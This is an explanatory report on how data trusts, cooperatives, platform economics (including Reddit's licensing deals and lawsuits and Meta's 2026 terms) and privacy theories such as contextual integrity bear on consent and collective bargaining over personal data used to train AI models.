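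After signing, the cooperative has to check what the developer does. Vincent and colleagues call for systems that record where data came from and where it went, and for escrow, in which a third party holds something until both sides have met their terms. Without a right to inspect, the cooperative has to take the developer's word, as Maria did under PDPP. But 50,000 people can pay a lawyer to pursue a broken promise, which Maria probably can't do alone.

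Finally, the cooperative distributes the proceeds. If the developer pays £1 million and running costs take a fifth, each member receives £16. Siddarth suggests that benefits could also come in kind, which here might mean free use of the translation model. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, says online advertising costs each UK household about £1,000 a year through higher prices, but it gives no such figure for AI training. A limit on what the developer may do with their chats could easily be worth more than £16 to most members.

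### Delegation and competition law

The negotiation assumes that Maria can hand her data rights to someone else. A legal report commissioned by the Open Data Institute in 2019 concluded that data cannot be property in the sense that trust law requires, so nobody can hold it on trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trustee holds rights, and could hold data rights whether or not data itself counts as property. A trustee who looks after a bank account, for example, holds only a right to payment from the bank.

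That reply is persuasive on trust law but leaves a problem in data protection law. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a qualifying non-profit body to complain or go to court for them. It does not mention the rights to see, move or erase data, which a trustee would use every day. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that people could not delegate these rights without new legislation. They thought national parliaments could probably pass it without breaching EU law, because companies' duties would stay the same whoever made the request. In 2023, Duncan reported that both the GDPR and the EU's Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data intermediaries, still ruled out delegation.

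The sources disagree about what the Data Governance Act requires of intermediaries. Duncan reads it as imposing a fiduciary burden, since intermediaries must act in people's best interest. Henderson and Prewitt complain that it treats them as marketplaces. The two readings are closer than they look, because an intermediary can have a duty to help Maria well without having any power to decide for her. For now, it could prepare requests for her to send in her own name, which saves her work but leaves every decision with her. A group that records new data for the purpose can start more easily, because it does not have to get data from a company first.

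Competition law is another obstacle. Authorities normally treat rival sellers who agree on a price as a cartel, and a data union exists to get many sellers to agree. Vincent and colleagues think such legal fears may be the most basic barrier, since people will not organise if they expect a lawsuit. They want regulators to publish "safe harbours", rules that tell such groups in advance what they may do. In the United States, a doctrine called Parker immunity might also help, because it shields some conduct from federal competition law when a state government has authorised it.

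They argue for special treatment on the grounds that joint bargaining corrects an imbalance between a few large buyers and many weak sellers, which is also the reasoning behind trade unions. Vincent and colleagues accept that this power could go too far and that a "labor cartel" would also be unhealthy. The risk seems greater for a group of competing newspapers than for people like Maria, who do not sell their chats as a business. Even so, if all the large data cooperatives formed a federation that set one price, it would look a lot like a cartel.

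### Absent members and other routes to the data

Data trusts, cooperatives and unions have little power if few people join them. Delacroix and Lawrence expect interest to be low because many people do not know how much data companies collect about them, and they worry that trusts will end up serving only the people who do know. Their most radical remedy is to assign everyone who makes no choice to a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries automatically enrol workers in a pension. They would require frequent reminders, an easy way to leave and regular reviews of the trust's terms.

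Default enrolment would give trusts enough members but weaken the claim that those members had consented. If a default trust allowed a developer to train on Maria's chats, she would be in a similar position to a ChatGPT user who has never opened the settings menu, except that the trustees would owe her loyalty and OpenAI does not. The trust would therefore protect her, perhaps well, but her silence would still be poor evidence that she agreed. A default trust that refused training until a member opted in would avoid this problem.

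*From Community Network to Community Data* (2025), a paper on rural data sharing, warns that members become harder to keep engaged and in control as a cooperative grows. Nesta also points to the cost of handling transactions for millions of people, and to the danger that power will corrupt a data union as it has other organisations that began with good intentions. A union needs many members to bargain with a large developer, but it may have lost touch with them by the time it is big enough. Fiduciary duties help because they bind the leaders even when no members vote.

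Developers may also not need the cooperative if they can get similar data by scraping the web, buying from a broker or approaching members one by one. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* argues that groups should therefore create and control datasets that are unique and not public. RadicalxChange and its partners have set up a legal framework for recordings of UK choirs and are working on a tool for news organisations to manage permission to train on their archives. Vincent and colleagues add that groups should publish and license their work in ways that prevent developers from training on it without negotiating.

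Henderson and Prewitt consider leaks by a coalition's own members. A coalition can't stop members from copying data they can see, but it might withhold proof that the copies are genuine, so that buyers would pay less for them. This could work for medical records or financial data, where one false entry matters. It would be less effective against a developer that trains on billions of web pages without verifying each one.

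The choir strategy suits data that does not exist until a group creates it, but most personal data is not created that way. The company that runs Maria's chatbot has her chats from the moment she types them, so her cooperative's only leverage over it is the opt-out. The cooperative has much more leverage over a rival developer that has no bilingual chats of its own. Collective bargaining may therefore work best against the companies that hold the least data about the members.

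### Control over the trained model

Even a successful negotiation normally ends with the developer owning the model. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* that existing collective bodies govern data but stop short of governing the models trained on it. They divide control into storage (where the files are and who can open them), circulation (the terms on which the files move, including payment and exit) and learning (who may train a model and who controls the result). They found that the communities of artists they studied had established real control over storage and circulation. The artists could often consent to training, but had little say over the model afterwards.

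The TRANSFER Data Trust is a cooperative, despite its name, that began when a gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, members vote every quarter on how to run the trust, and a commission on sales goes back to them once a year. Members can withdraw a work from the archive, but they have no comparable way to remove it from a model trained on it.

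Fifteen choirs had a similar experience when they recorded an AI training dataset for an exhibition at the Serpentine, a London gallery. They had a data steward and a legal framework to protect them, and they agreed to the training. But they do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition.

Perry and colleagues also warn against treating federated learning as an answer. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a coordinator, which combines them into one model. Google's Gboard keyboard works this way. The data stays on the device, which would satisfy Hardjono and Pentland's rule that records never leave their store, but the company that organises the training still keeps the model.

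Governing the model would mean extending members' decisions from the files to the weights. For Maria's cooperative, the difference might look like this:

| Decision | About the chats | About the translation model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who may read them | Who may use the model or download its weights |
| Adaptation | Who may edit or combine them | Who may fine-tune it for another task |
| Sharing | Whether the developer may pass them on | Whether the developer may sell or publish it |
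| Withdrawal | Whether to delete them | Whether to retire it or train it again without a member's chats |

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treats models as a resource to govern separately from data. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how villages manage shared fisheries and forests without private owners or state control. She found that lasting arrangements tend to have monitors who answer to the users and penalties that start small and grow. A cooperative could copy this by having its own auditors test the model. It might warn the developer after a first breach, stop supplying new chats after a second and end the licence after a third.

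Perry and colleagues list two open problems: withdrawing from a trained model, and tracing whose work went into a model after someone has merged it with other models. Small groups also lack computing power. Publishing the weights would stop the developer from keeping the model to itself, and Creative Commons, the licensing non-profit, has proposed a signal that people can use to request this. But the signal binds only developers who choose to respect it, and members cannot withdraw the weights once they are public.

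The paper is about artists, and its demands suit a small model trained on one community's work better than a general chatbot. Fifteen choirs can plausibly claim a say over a model that generates singing in their voices. Maria's cooperative has a fair claim over a translation model fine-tuned on its chats, but a weak one over a general model if it supplied only a tiny fraction of the training text. The cooperative's surest way to control a model would be to train one itself and keep the weights, an option that RadicalxChange also gives its intermediaries. The translation developer would then need the cooperative's permission to use the model, and would never receive the chats.

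## Why platforms resist, and why one person's refusal carries little weight

Pods, trusts and cooperatives all need platforms to release the personal data they now hold, read it from a store that someone else runs, or at least stop using it when people refuse. The economic case for doubt is that platforms earn more by doing none of these things, and that one person's refusal barely changes what a platform can learn or what a developer can train.

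### What a platform would give up

If a pod let a new fitness app start with years of a runner's history, the app that recorded that history would lose an advantage. Exclusive data therefore protects an established company even if the company never sells any. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) presents an economic model in which selling data makes a firm more likely to be replaced by a rival, so firms hoard data that others could have put to good use.

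Advertising gives platforms another reason to resist. If each purpose required separate permission, someone could let a social network use their interests to pick posts but not advertisements.

Reading from other people's stores also costs money. A platform that keeps every post in its own database can find the day's most popular ones in a fraction of a second. If the posts were spread over thousands of pods, it would have to query servers it doesn't run, some of them slow or offline. It could avoid this by keeping its own copy, but then its users would have little more control than before.

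The adoption problem that has held Solid back applies even to a small app with no exclusive data to protect. Suppose supporting pods costs £100,000 a year and a new customer is worth £5. To break even, the app needs 20,000 customers who would not have come otherwise. If only 5,000 people in its market have a pod, it will sensibly wait. An established platform has the same costs to recover and would also lose its exclusive data.

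### What Reddit earns from its users' posts

Reddit publishes its accounts, so we can compare its income from licensing users' posts with its income from advertising. It made licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Google pays about $60 million a year, according to *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, an article on the investor site Insider Monkey. Reddit has not published what OpenAI pays.

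Reddit's accounts put licensing under "other revenue", along with some smaller items. This revenue rose from $15.2 million in 2023, before the deals, to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140 million in 2025 (Reddit, 2026). At the end of 2025, customers with long contracts, mainly for content licences, still had $143.7 million to pay. Reddit expected $118.9 million of that in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027, so most of the guaranteed income will soon run out unless it signs new deals.

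Reddit counted 121.4 million daily users and 471.6 million weekly users in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing the year's revenue by either number gives a rough value per person.

| Revenue in 2025 | Total | Per daily user | Per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $2,062 million | $16.99 | $4.37 |
| Other revenue, including all licensing | $140 million | $1.15 | $0.30 |
| Google's licence alone, as reported | About $60 million | $0.49 | $0.13 |

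If Reddit paid its daily users all of its other revenue, each would get $1.15 a year. This average is crude because more than half of the daily users were not logged in, and many of them have probably never written a post, while people who wrote thousands of posts in 2012 may no longer visit. Dividing the money among only the logged-in daily users gives $2.76 each. Licensing has grown since then, but the amount per user is still small. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026) reports other revenue of $48 million for the third quarter of 2026, which comes to about $1.47 per daily user over a full year.

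Reddit might also turn down licensing money to protect its advertising income. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described a sharp fall in Reddit's share price on reports that it would not extend the deal. Google's AI-written answers can draw on Reddit discussions without sending readers to the site, where they would see advertisements. At the average rate in the table, Reddit earns $60 million in advertising from 3.5 million daily users, or about 3% of its audience. In October, Reddit warned that falling search traffic could cut its daily users by a low-double-digit percentage. Visitors from search are worth less than the average, because Rijo notes that people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, but the traffic at stake is still worth much more than the licence.

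Reddit has responded by restricting access further. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the company planned to start testing a login-only version of the site in the last quarter of 2026, partly to improve advertising and partly to keep AI companies from scraping. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes the same move across social networks and argues that Reddit should charge more for its data. A login wall might suit users who dislike crawlers, but Reddit would still choose which developers could buy their posts. It would also have more reason to stop those posts from reaching developers by another route, such as a pod.

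### Reddit's lawsuits against scrapers

A licence is worth little if developers can take the same posts for free, so Reddit also sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company's bots had copied posts to train Claude. Reddit brought five claims under California law, including breach of its user agreement, interference with its servers and unfair competition. Anthropic tried to have a federal court treat the dispute as a copyright case, which might have let it argue that training is fair use.

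In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to a state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses that the order settled which court would hear the case, not who should win it. Some sentences in the order read like findings, such as the statement that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but they rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

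Reddit's other suit involves SerpApi, which sells data it extracts from search results, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reddit accuses SerpApi of taking Reddit posts from Google's results pages and selling them to Perplexity for training, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case go ahead (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The case was still at an early stage in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit (Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

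Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, objects that the copyright in the disputed posts belongs to Reddit's users rather than to Reddit. He adds that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. A judge dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi in July 2026, though Google may refile it.

Reddit's case against Anthropic shows why copyright gives users less power than it seems to. Reddit can sue over its servers and terms of use, which users don't have. It also accuses Anthropic of interfering with the privacy promises Reddit makes to users. If Reddit wins, developers will have to negotiate with Reddit, but its claims would not require them to negotiate with the person who wrote the post.

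### Meta's October 2026 terms

In October 2026, Meta announced new commercial terms that would have let it collect data beyond its own platforms by crawling the websites of businesses that use its products. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) explains that the terms covered any business with a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel, even if it had never bought an advertisement. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) quotes the clause that would have let Meta use what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products.

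A dental practice in Leeds might keep a Facebook page so that patients can check its opening hours. Under that wording, Meta could have crawled the practice's own website and trained on its staff biographies and patient testimonials. The practice could have refused only by giving up its Facebook page.

News publishers protested as soon as the terms became public on 15 October. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes the sequence. On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of crawled content to "advertising and business products". On 23 October it moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, and on 28 October it promised to consult publishers first. Courts in Norway and Brazil then temporarily blocked the terms, and the UK's competition authority opened an investigation. By 5 November Meta had withdrawn the preview of the terms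 and paused them indefinitely.

Meta's updated terms did not take effect on 20 November, so the old ones stayed in force. But Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, notes that Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for AI training. If Maria's practice has bought even one advertisement under those terms, the pause may not help it.

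Removing "train" was also a smaller concession than it looked. Manic (2026) points out in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* that Meta kept the word "develop", which could easily cover training a model for an advertising product. Manic doubts that a protest would succeed a second time.

The people who objected succeeded this time because they had lawyers and trade associations. In Norway, 180 media companies backed the court case. A dental practice has no such organisation behind it. The patients whose testimonials Meta might have collected were not parties to the terms, but the practice's agreement would have covered their data.

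### How one person's data reveals another's

The economics paper *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models what happens when one person's agreement to share data reveals information about someone else. In the model, a platform offers people money for their data, and each person decides alone. The argument is easiest to follow with two people and made-up numbers.

Ann and Bob are siblings who live together, and a platform wants to know each one's risk of heart disease. Ann is about to apply for life insurance, so full disclosure of her risk would cost her £10. Bob already has a policy, and disclosure would cost him £1. The platform gains £3 for each person whose risk it knows completely.

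The siblings' risks have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 would mean that Bob's risk revealed nothing about Ann's and 1 would mean that it revealed everything. Suppose the platform measures both risks on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If it knows nothing about Ann, its best guess is the average, and its expected squared error is 1. Once it knows Bob's risk b, its best guess for Ann is 0.8 × b, and the error falls to

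1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The error has dropped by 64%, so in the model's terms Bob's data has leaked 64% of Ann's information. Bob sells his data for £1, which just covers his own loss.

| | Gains | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | £1 payment | £1 from disclosure | £0 |
| Ann | Nothing | 64% of £10 | −£6.40 |
| Platform | £3 for Bob and £1.92 for Ann | £1 payment | +£3.92 |
| Total | | | −£2.48 |

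Ann never agreed to anything, and she loses more than the platform gains. Her refusal still protects the remaining 36% of her information. But data externalities push prices down. If she changed her mind and sold, she would accept £3.60 instead of £10, because she would have only £3.60 left to lose.

The correlation decides whether the sale does harm overall. For any correlation ρ, the total is

2 − 7ρ²

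If the risks are unrelated, Bob's sale adds £2 and hurts nobody, but once the correlation between them (ρ) passes about 0.53, the group as a whole would be better off if Bob could not sell. Acemoglu and colleagues find conditions under which closing a data market would improve welfare. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

As more people sell their data, Ann loses more privacy and the platform pays each seller less. If ten people like Bob sell, each with a correlation of 0.8 with Ann and with one another, 78% of Ann's information leaks. Any nine of them also reveal 78% of what the platform wants to know about the tenth, so each accepts 22p instead of £1. The platform pays about £2.20 for data that would have cost £10 if the ten people's data had been uncorrelated.

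*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to a firm, which uses it to set prices. Each consumer asks to be paid only for the difference their own data makes. As the number of consumers grows, that difference shrinks towards zero and so does the payment, while the intermediary's profit keeps growing. Removing names does not prevent this. A firm that buys anonymous records can't set a personal price for each consumer, but it can still learn that people in a particular town will pay more and raise the price for all of them.

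Both papers support the argument for collective bargaining, at least when the group includes the people who would bear the loss. Bob's sale costs the siblings £7.40 between them, and the platform gains only £4.92 from his data before paying for it. If the siblings decided together, they would turn down any price the platform could pay without losing money.

### What a refusal means for AI training

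These models fit AI training less well than they fit advertising or insurance. In them, the harm comes from inferring something about a particular person, such as Ann's risk of heart disease. A developer training a translation model needs enough examples of people writing in two languages, and Bob's will usually do just as well as Ann's.

For bargaining, that is even worse news than a 64% leak. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how a language model's prediction error depends on the amount of training text. They found that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to

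D^(−0.28)

where D is the number of tokens. Doubling the text cuts this part by about 18%. Taking away Maria's one part in 50 million raises it by about six parts in a billion. Even if 1% of the text disappeared, it would rise by less than 0.3%. The exponent varies between models and datasets, but no plausible value would make Maria's chats matter to a general model.

Most people who chat in English about recipes and work emails have no bargaining power, but people with rare data have some because the developer can't easily replace them. A few hundred speakers of a language with little written material online could make a real difference to a translation model, and patients with an unusual disease could do the same for a medical one.

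A refusal can still do more for Ann than these models imply. If her chats stay out of the training data, the AI model can't repeat them, however much Bob has shared. But her opt-out doesn't cover what Bob tells a chatbot about her. A model trained on other people's data might also help an insurer guess her risk from a few facts about her. And if she were a translator, she could lose customers to a model trained on other translators' work, even if her own was left out.

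### Why Jones and Tonetti reach the opposite result

Jones and Tonetti are far more hopeful about individual control. They start from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning one firm's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Recordings from one company's cars could help every company train a self-driving system, whereas only one company at a time can use a factory. Society therefore gains when many firms use the same data.

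Firms that own the data give up much of this gain because they fear being overtaken if they share it. They also give too little weight to their customers' privacy. Consumers who own the data can sell it to several firms at once and hold some back if selling it would sacrifice too much privacy. In the model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. Ownership by firms does worse, and a ban on sharing data between firms does worst in the paper's numerical example.

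The papers disagree because they start from different assumptions.

| Assumption | Acemoglu and colleagues; Bergemann and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| What the data is for | Learning about the people it describes | Making products better |
| What causes a person's privacy loss | Their own data and other people's | Their own data only |
| How data gets its price | The buyer makes an offer that people can only accept or refuse | People sell through intermediaries that competition keeps from making a profit |

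The second row matters most. In the example above, Ann and Bob already own their data, since the platform must pay Bob before using his. Ownership doesn't help Ann because the sale that hurts her is Bob's, and she can't refuse it. If Bob's data revealed nothing about her, as Jones and Tonetti assume, his sale would add £2 and ownership would work well.

Jones and Tonetti's account of what data is used for is closer to AI training, since developers collect text to improve a translation model, not to learn about Maria. The more pessimistic papers seem closer to the truth about prices, because a handful of large developers and platforms write the terms, and users can accept them or leave.

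Jones and Tonetti also leave out the effort of deciding. If Maria's time is worth £12 an hour, the five minutes she spends reading a request are worth £1, roughly a daily Reddit user's share of the licensing money for a whole year. A rational person would ignore the request, and reading one every week would take up time worth more than the store could pay her.

Consumer ownership may also disappoint anyone who wants it in order to limit training. In the model, it is the better arrangement because consumers would sell their data more widely than firms do. If the model is right, ownership would probably lead to more training on personal data, though with payment and some room to refuse.

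### What could change platforms' incentives

Laws could force platforms to release data, and data portability rules already try to do this. Where no such rule applies, the companies most likely to support personal data stores are those with little data of their own, such as the makers of new chatbots. Their support would give people a reason to fill a data store even if the largest platforms never joined, but a new company that succeeded would then have its own data to protect.

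The decline of advertising could matter more. ykevinzhang observes that when an AI agent browses for someone, no human sees the advertisements, and that websites may instead charge AI companies for each page they crawl. A platform that relied on these fees would need people to keep writing things worth buying. To keep them, it might offer them a share of the money or a say in who buys their writing. Reddit is far from that point, since its non-advertising revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold to match its 2025 advertising revenue.

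Court rulings could also make unlicensed data expensive. If Reddit wins its cases, developers will have more reason to pay for posts. But they would pay Reddit, which can deliver billions of posts under one contract, whereas buying from 100,000 pod owners would require 100,000 permissions. Such a ruling would help pods only if buyers also wanted proof that each author had agreed.

None of this would help Ann, because the harm to her comes from Bob's sale. The textbook remedy for harm to a third party is a tax equal to the harm. A £6.40 tax on the sale would exceed the platform's £3.92 profit, so the sale would not happen. But no tax office could set the right amount, because it would have to know how closely every pair of people resembled each other and how much each of them minded.

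Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted mediator instead. It would collect people's data, remove whatever revealed something about those who had not agreed to share, and pass the rest to the platform. In the example, the mediator would subtract 0.8 times Ann's risk from Bob's. The platform would then learn nothing about Ann and 36% of what it wanted to know about Bob. It would gain £1.08 and pay Bob 36p, and the total would rise from a loss of £2.48 to a gain of 72p.

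A platform would not volunteer for this, because its profit would fall from £3.92 to 72p. The mediator could make the subtraction only if it knew Ann's risk, so she would have to trust the mediator with her data to keep the platform from learning about her through Bob.

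## The contextual integrity case against relying on consent

In the economic models, Bob's sale would be unobjectionable if someone compensated Ann for her £6.40 loss. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum would first ask whether the platform should be learning about Ann's heart at all. Under her theory, contextual integrity, people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms may require consent, but it often isn't the most important condition. If she is right, a personal data store that asked for permission flawlessly could still allow uses of data that violate privacy and block some that don't.

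### How the theory judges a flow of information

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum wanted to explain why surveillance in public places can be wrong even though anyone may look at a person in the street. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life has separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a summary of her article, gives the example that patients should expect to discuss their illness with a doctor, but not their salary.

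Helen Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, argues that people have a right to a world that mostly meets their expectations about where information goes, rather than a right to control information or keep it from others. Those expectations can cover public records too, because "public" does not mean "up for grabs".

Contextual integrity describes every flow of information by five parameters, which Nissenbaum sets out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Three are people or organisations in particular roles: the sender, the recipient and the subject, whom the information is about. The fourth is the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion or consent. Nissenbaum points out that when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained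 Facebook users' data, people objected to the recipient as well as to the missing consent.

To judge a new practice, an analyst first compares it with the established norms of the setting and provisionally treats any departure from them as a violation. The analyst then asks whether the departure is justified, given the interests of the people it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, doctors must report some infectious diseases to health officials, regardless of the patient's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts this because preventing the spread of disease is one purpose of health care. Her theory would therefore sometimes give people less control over their data than a pod does.

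### A support-group post becomes training data

Suppose Leila belongs to a members-only online group for people with lupus. She writes that her new tablets have made her depressed, that she hasn't told her employer, and that her sister has just received the same diagnosis. Two years later, the company that runs the site licenses the site's archive to a developer, which trains a commercial chatbot on it. Leila had clicked "agree" when she joined, and the terms allowed the company to share posts with partners.

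| Parameter | When Leila posts | When the developer gets the post |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Leila, as a fellow patient | The company that runs the site |
| Recipient | Other people with lupus | An AI developer |
| Subject | Leila and her sister | Leila and her sister |
| Type of information | Symptoms, treatment and feelings | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, in return for other members' stories | Sale under the site's terms |

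Three of the five parameters have changed, so the licence fails at the first stage, and it probably fails at the second too. The group exists so that patients can help each other cope. Members who expect an AI developer to get their posts will write less about depression or their employers, and the group will become less useful even to members who don't mind the training. Nissenbaum makes the same argument about patients who lie to their doctors, or stay away, because they fear where their records might go.

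Leila's click does not fix this. It could change the transmission principle for her own words, but her sister is also a subject of the post and never agreed to anything. The other members replied believing that the conversation was confidential. Her click also doesn't make a commercial chatbot serve the purposes of a support group. The company itself chose to call its site a support group. According to *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011), a company that uses such a name invites people to judge it by the norms of that kind of place.

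The result could be different if a university hospital trained a small model on the same posts to detect side effects of lupus drugs, and shared what it learned with the group. The sender and recipient would again change, but this use would serve the purposes of health care, so it might pass the second stage. A rule based only on consent would treat the two cases the same, because Leila's click covers both.

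None of the five parameters covers how information is used, which matters for AI training. If the company that runs the group trained a chatbot on the posts itself, the posts would not change hands, and the table would show little difference. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for use. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, mainly because a company can now get around limits on data sharing by buying the firm that holds the data. AI training strengthens the case because the company behind Maria's chatbot already has her chats, and she may object to the change from reading them to training on them.

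### Notices and unforeseen uses

Under Nissenbaum's "transparency paradox," a privacy notice that describes every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for anyone to read. Shortening it removes the details that matter, such as who the company's partners are and what they have promised. Better writing would not solve this problem, though the usual complaint about privacy notices is that lawyers write them badly.

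The consent screen in the draft Personal Data Portability Protocol would run into this problem. "Purpose: AI training" is short, but Maria might also want to know whether the developer will sell the model or publish its weights, and how likely the model is to repeat her messages. Each answer would make the screen longer, and a dozen would make it look like the terms of service it was supposed to replace.

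The paradox is less of a problem for simple practices. Nissenbaum allows an exception for a service that shares information with no one and destroys it after each session, because a short notice can describe such a practice fully. An assistant that reads a flight booking from a pod and keeps no copy comes close to this. Personal data stores can therefore do much to make consent meaningful when an assistant only reads data, but less when a model is trained on it. The difficulty with training also depends on the model, since Maria can grasp the purpose of one translation model fairly easily, while a general chatbot has thousands of uses.

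No notice can describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, consider this problem fatal to notice and consent. Someone who posted on Reddit in 2012 could not have given informed consent to the training of ChatGPT. A user-held data store can help by limiting each permission to one purpose and asking again when the purpose changes. But developers train general models so that people can use them for tasks nobody listed in advance. If Maria agrees to "AI training", she knows what the developer will do with her chats but almost nothing about what other people will do with the model.

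Nissenbaum argues that consent works in medicine, even if patients understand surgery little better than they understand data use, because doctors train for years and answer to licensing boards and professional codes. A patient who signs the form is mostly trusting that system. In medical research, Barocas and Nissenbaum add, an ethics board must approve an unusual or risky study before anyone asks a patient to join, which screens out unreasonable requests.

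This comparison gives data trusts and cooperatives a purpose beyond bargaining. The staff who would vet algorithms in Hardjono and Pentland's cooperative are a modest version of an ethics board. If they were competent and rejected bad requests, Maria could consent without understanding how a translation model works, much as a patient can consent to an operation.

### Inferring facts about people who refuse

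Target, an American retailer, had a baby shower registry in which some customers revealed that they were pregnant. Its analysts identified what set those customers' purchases apart and looked for the same patterns among other shoppers. Target could therefore infer that a woman was pregnant even if she had told nobody, because other women had signed up for the registry. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", since the few people who disclose something allow a company to infer it about everyone who resembles them.

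A little statistics shows how small the minority can be. Suppose 100,000 customers share a certain shopping pattern and 30% of them are pregnant. A retailer that learns the truth from a small number n of these customers, chosen at random, can estimate that percentage with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

If only 1,000 of the 100,000 customers disclose, the margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points. If all of them do, the retailer knows the percentage exactly. So if the true figure is 30% and 99% of customers refuse, its estimate will usually fall between 27% and 33%. The retailer would hardly notice the difference when deciding who should get vouchers for nappies.

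The calculation is reliable only if the people who disclose are typical, and often they won't be. Someone who joins a baby registry may shop differently from someone who doesn't, so the estimate could be badly wrong for the people who refused. But the error may not protect them, because the retailer might act on the estimate anyway.

Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, in which mundane facts such as purchases are used to infer something as intimate as a pregnancy. The norms for sharing purchase records may not suit what is inferred from them. Language models can also draw this kind of inference. A model trained on the posts of a few willing members of Leila's group might learn which turns of phrase tend to go with depression, and then recognise them in an email Leila writes.

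But the model can do this only if it is given the email, just as Target needed each woman's purchase records before it could guess anything about her. Keeping Leila's posts out of training would stop a model from repeating them but would barely affect what it could infer. Keeping her private emails out of her employer's AI system would protect her much better against inference. For preventing this harm, control over who can read the data matters more than control over training, and personal data stores already handle read access well.

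### When control becomes a burden

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog used to argue for more and better privacy settings, but he changed his mind in *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018). He argues that people can only choose from the options a company gives them, and that the company designs those options to suit itself. Even a well-designed choice takes time, and people have a limited amount of it. He reports that the average mobile app asks for about five permissions. At that rate, someone with 80 services would face about 400 decisions, and could face more if a service changed its terms. If they ignored the requests, companies could treat their silence as agreement.

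Hartzog tries to show that real control is impossible by imagining a world in which every user writes their own terms in an open text box. He says companies would never get started. Machine-readable policies weaken this argument, because Maria's policy for her pod is close to being such a text box, and software could compare thousands of policies with a company's request at almost no cost. But these policies don't let her force a company to accept her terms. Maria also still has to work out what she wants, because if software did that for her, the decision wouldn't be hers.

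A good default would save her much of that work. Hartzog agrees that protective defaults help, but says companies wear people down by asking again and again. A store could limit how often a developer may repeat a request, and a trust could decline to pass the request on at all.

Hartzog would keep some individual rights, such as access and deletion, but wants lawmakers to ban some data collection outright and to impose duties of loyalty and care on companies. In the interview *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), he extends the argument to AI and calls for baseline protections that cover everyone, regardless of what they agreed to. Delacroix and Lawrence would doubt the duty of loyalty, because they think a company that profits from users' data cannot also be loyal to those users.

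*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. Under the American approach, people "consent" by failing to opt out of terms they haven't read. The European rule, which requires a clear act of agreement, is better but unworkable when thousands of organisations each need consent for several purposes. Solove admits on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that even he can't make thoughtful privacy choices after 25 years of studying the subject. To judge one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and examine its algorithms and the data that trained them.

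Solove wants consent to count for less, but he wouldn't abolish it, because some people gladly trade their data for a discount and the law should respect that. "Murky consent" would give a company only a weak licence, which regulators could cancel. The company would also have four duties: to ask for consent properly, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risks. Leila's click might then let the company store her posts and show them to other members. Selling the posts to a chatbot developer would probably breach the second duty, since people don't join a lupus group expecting that.

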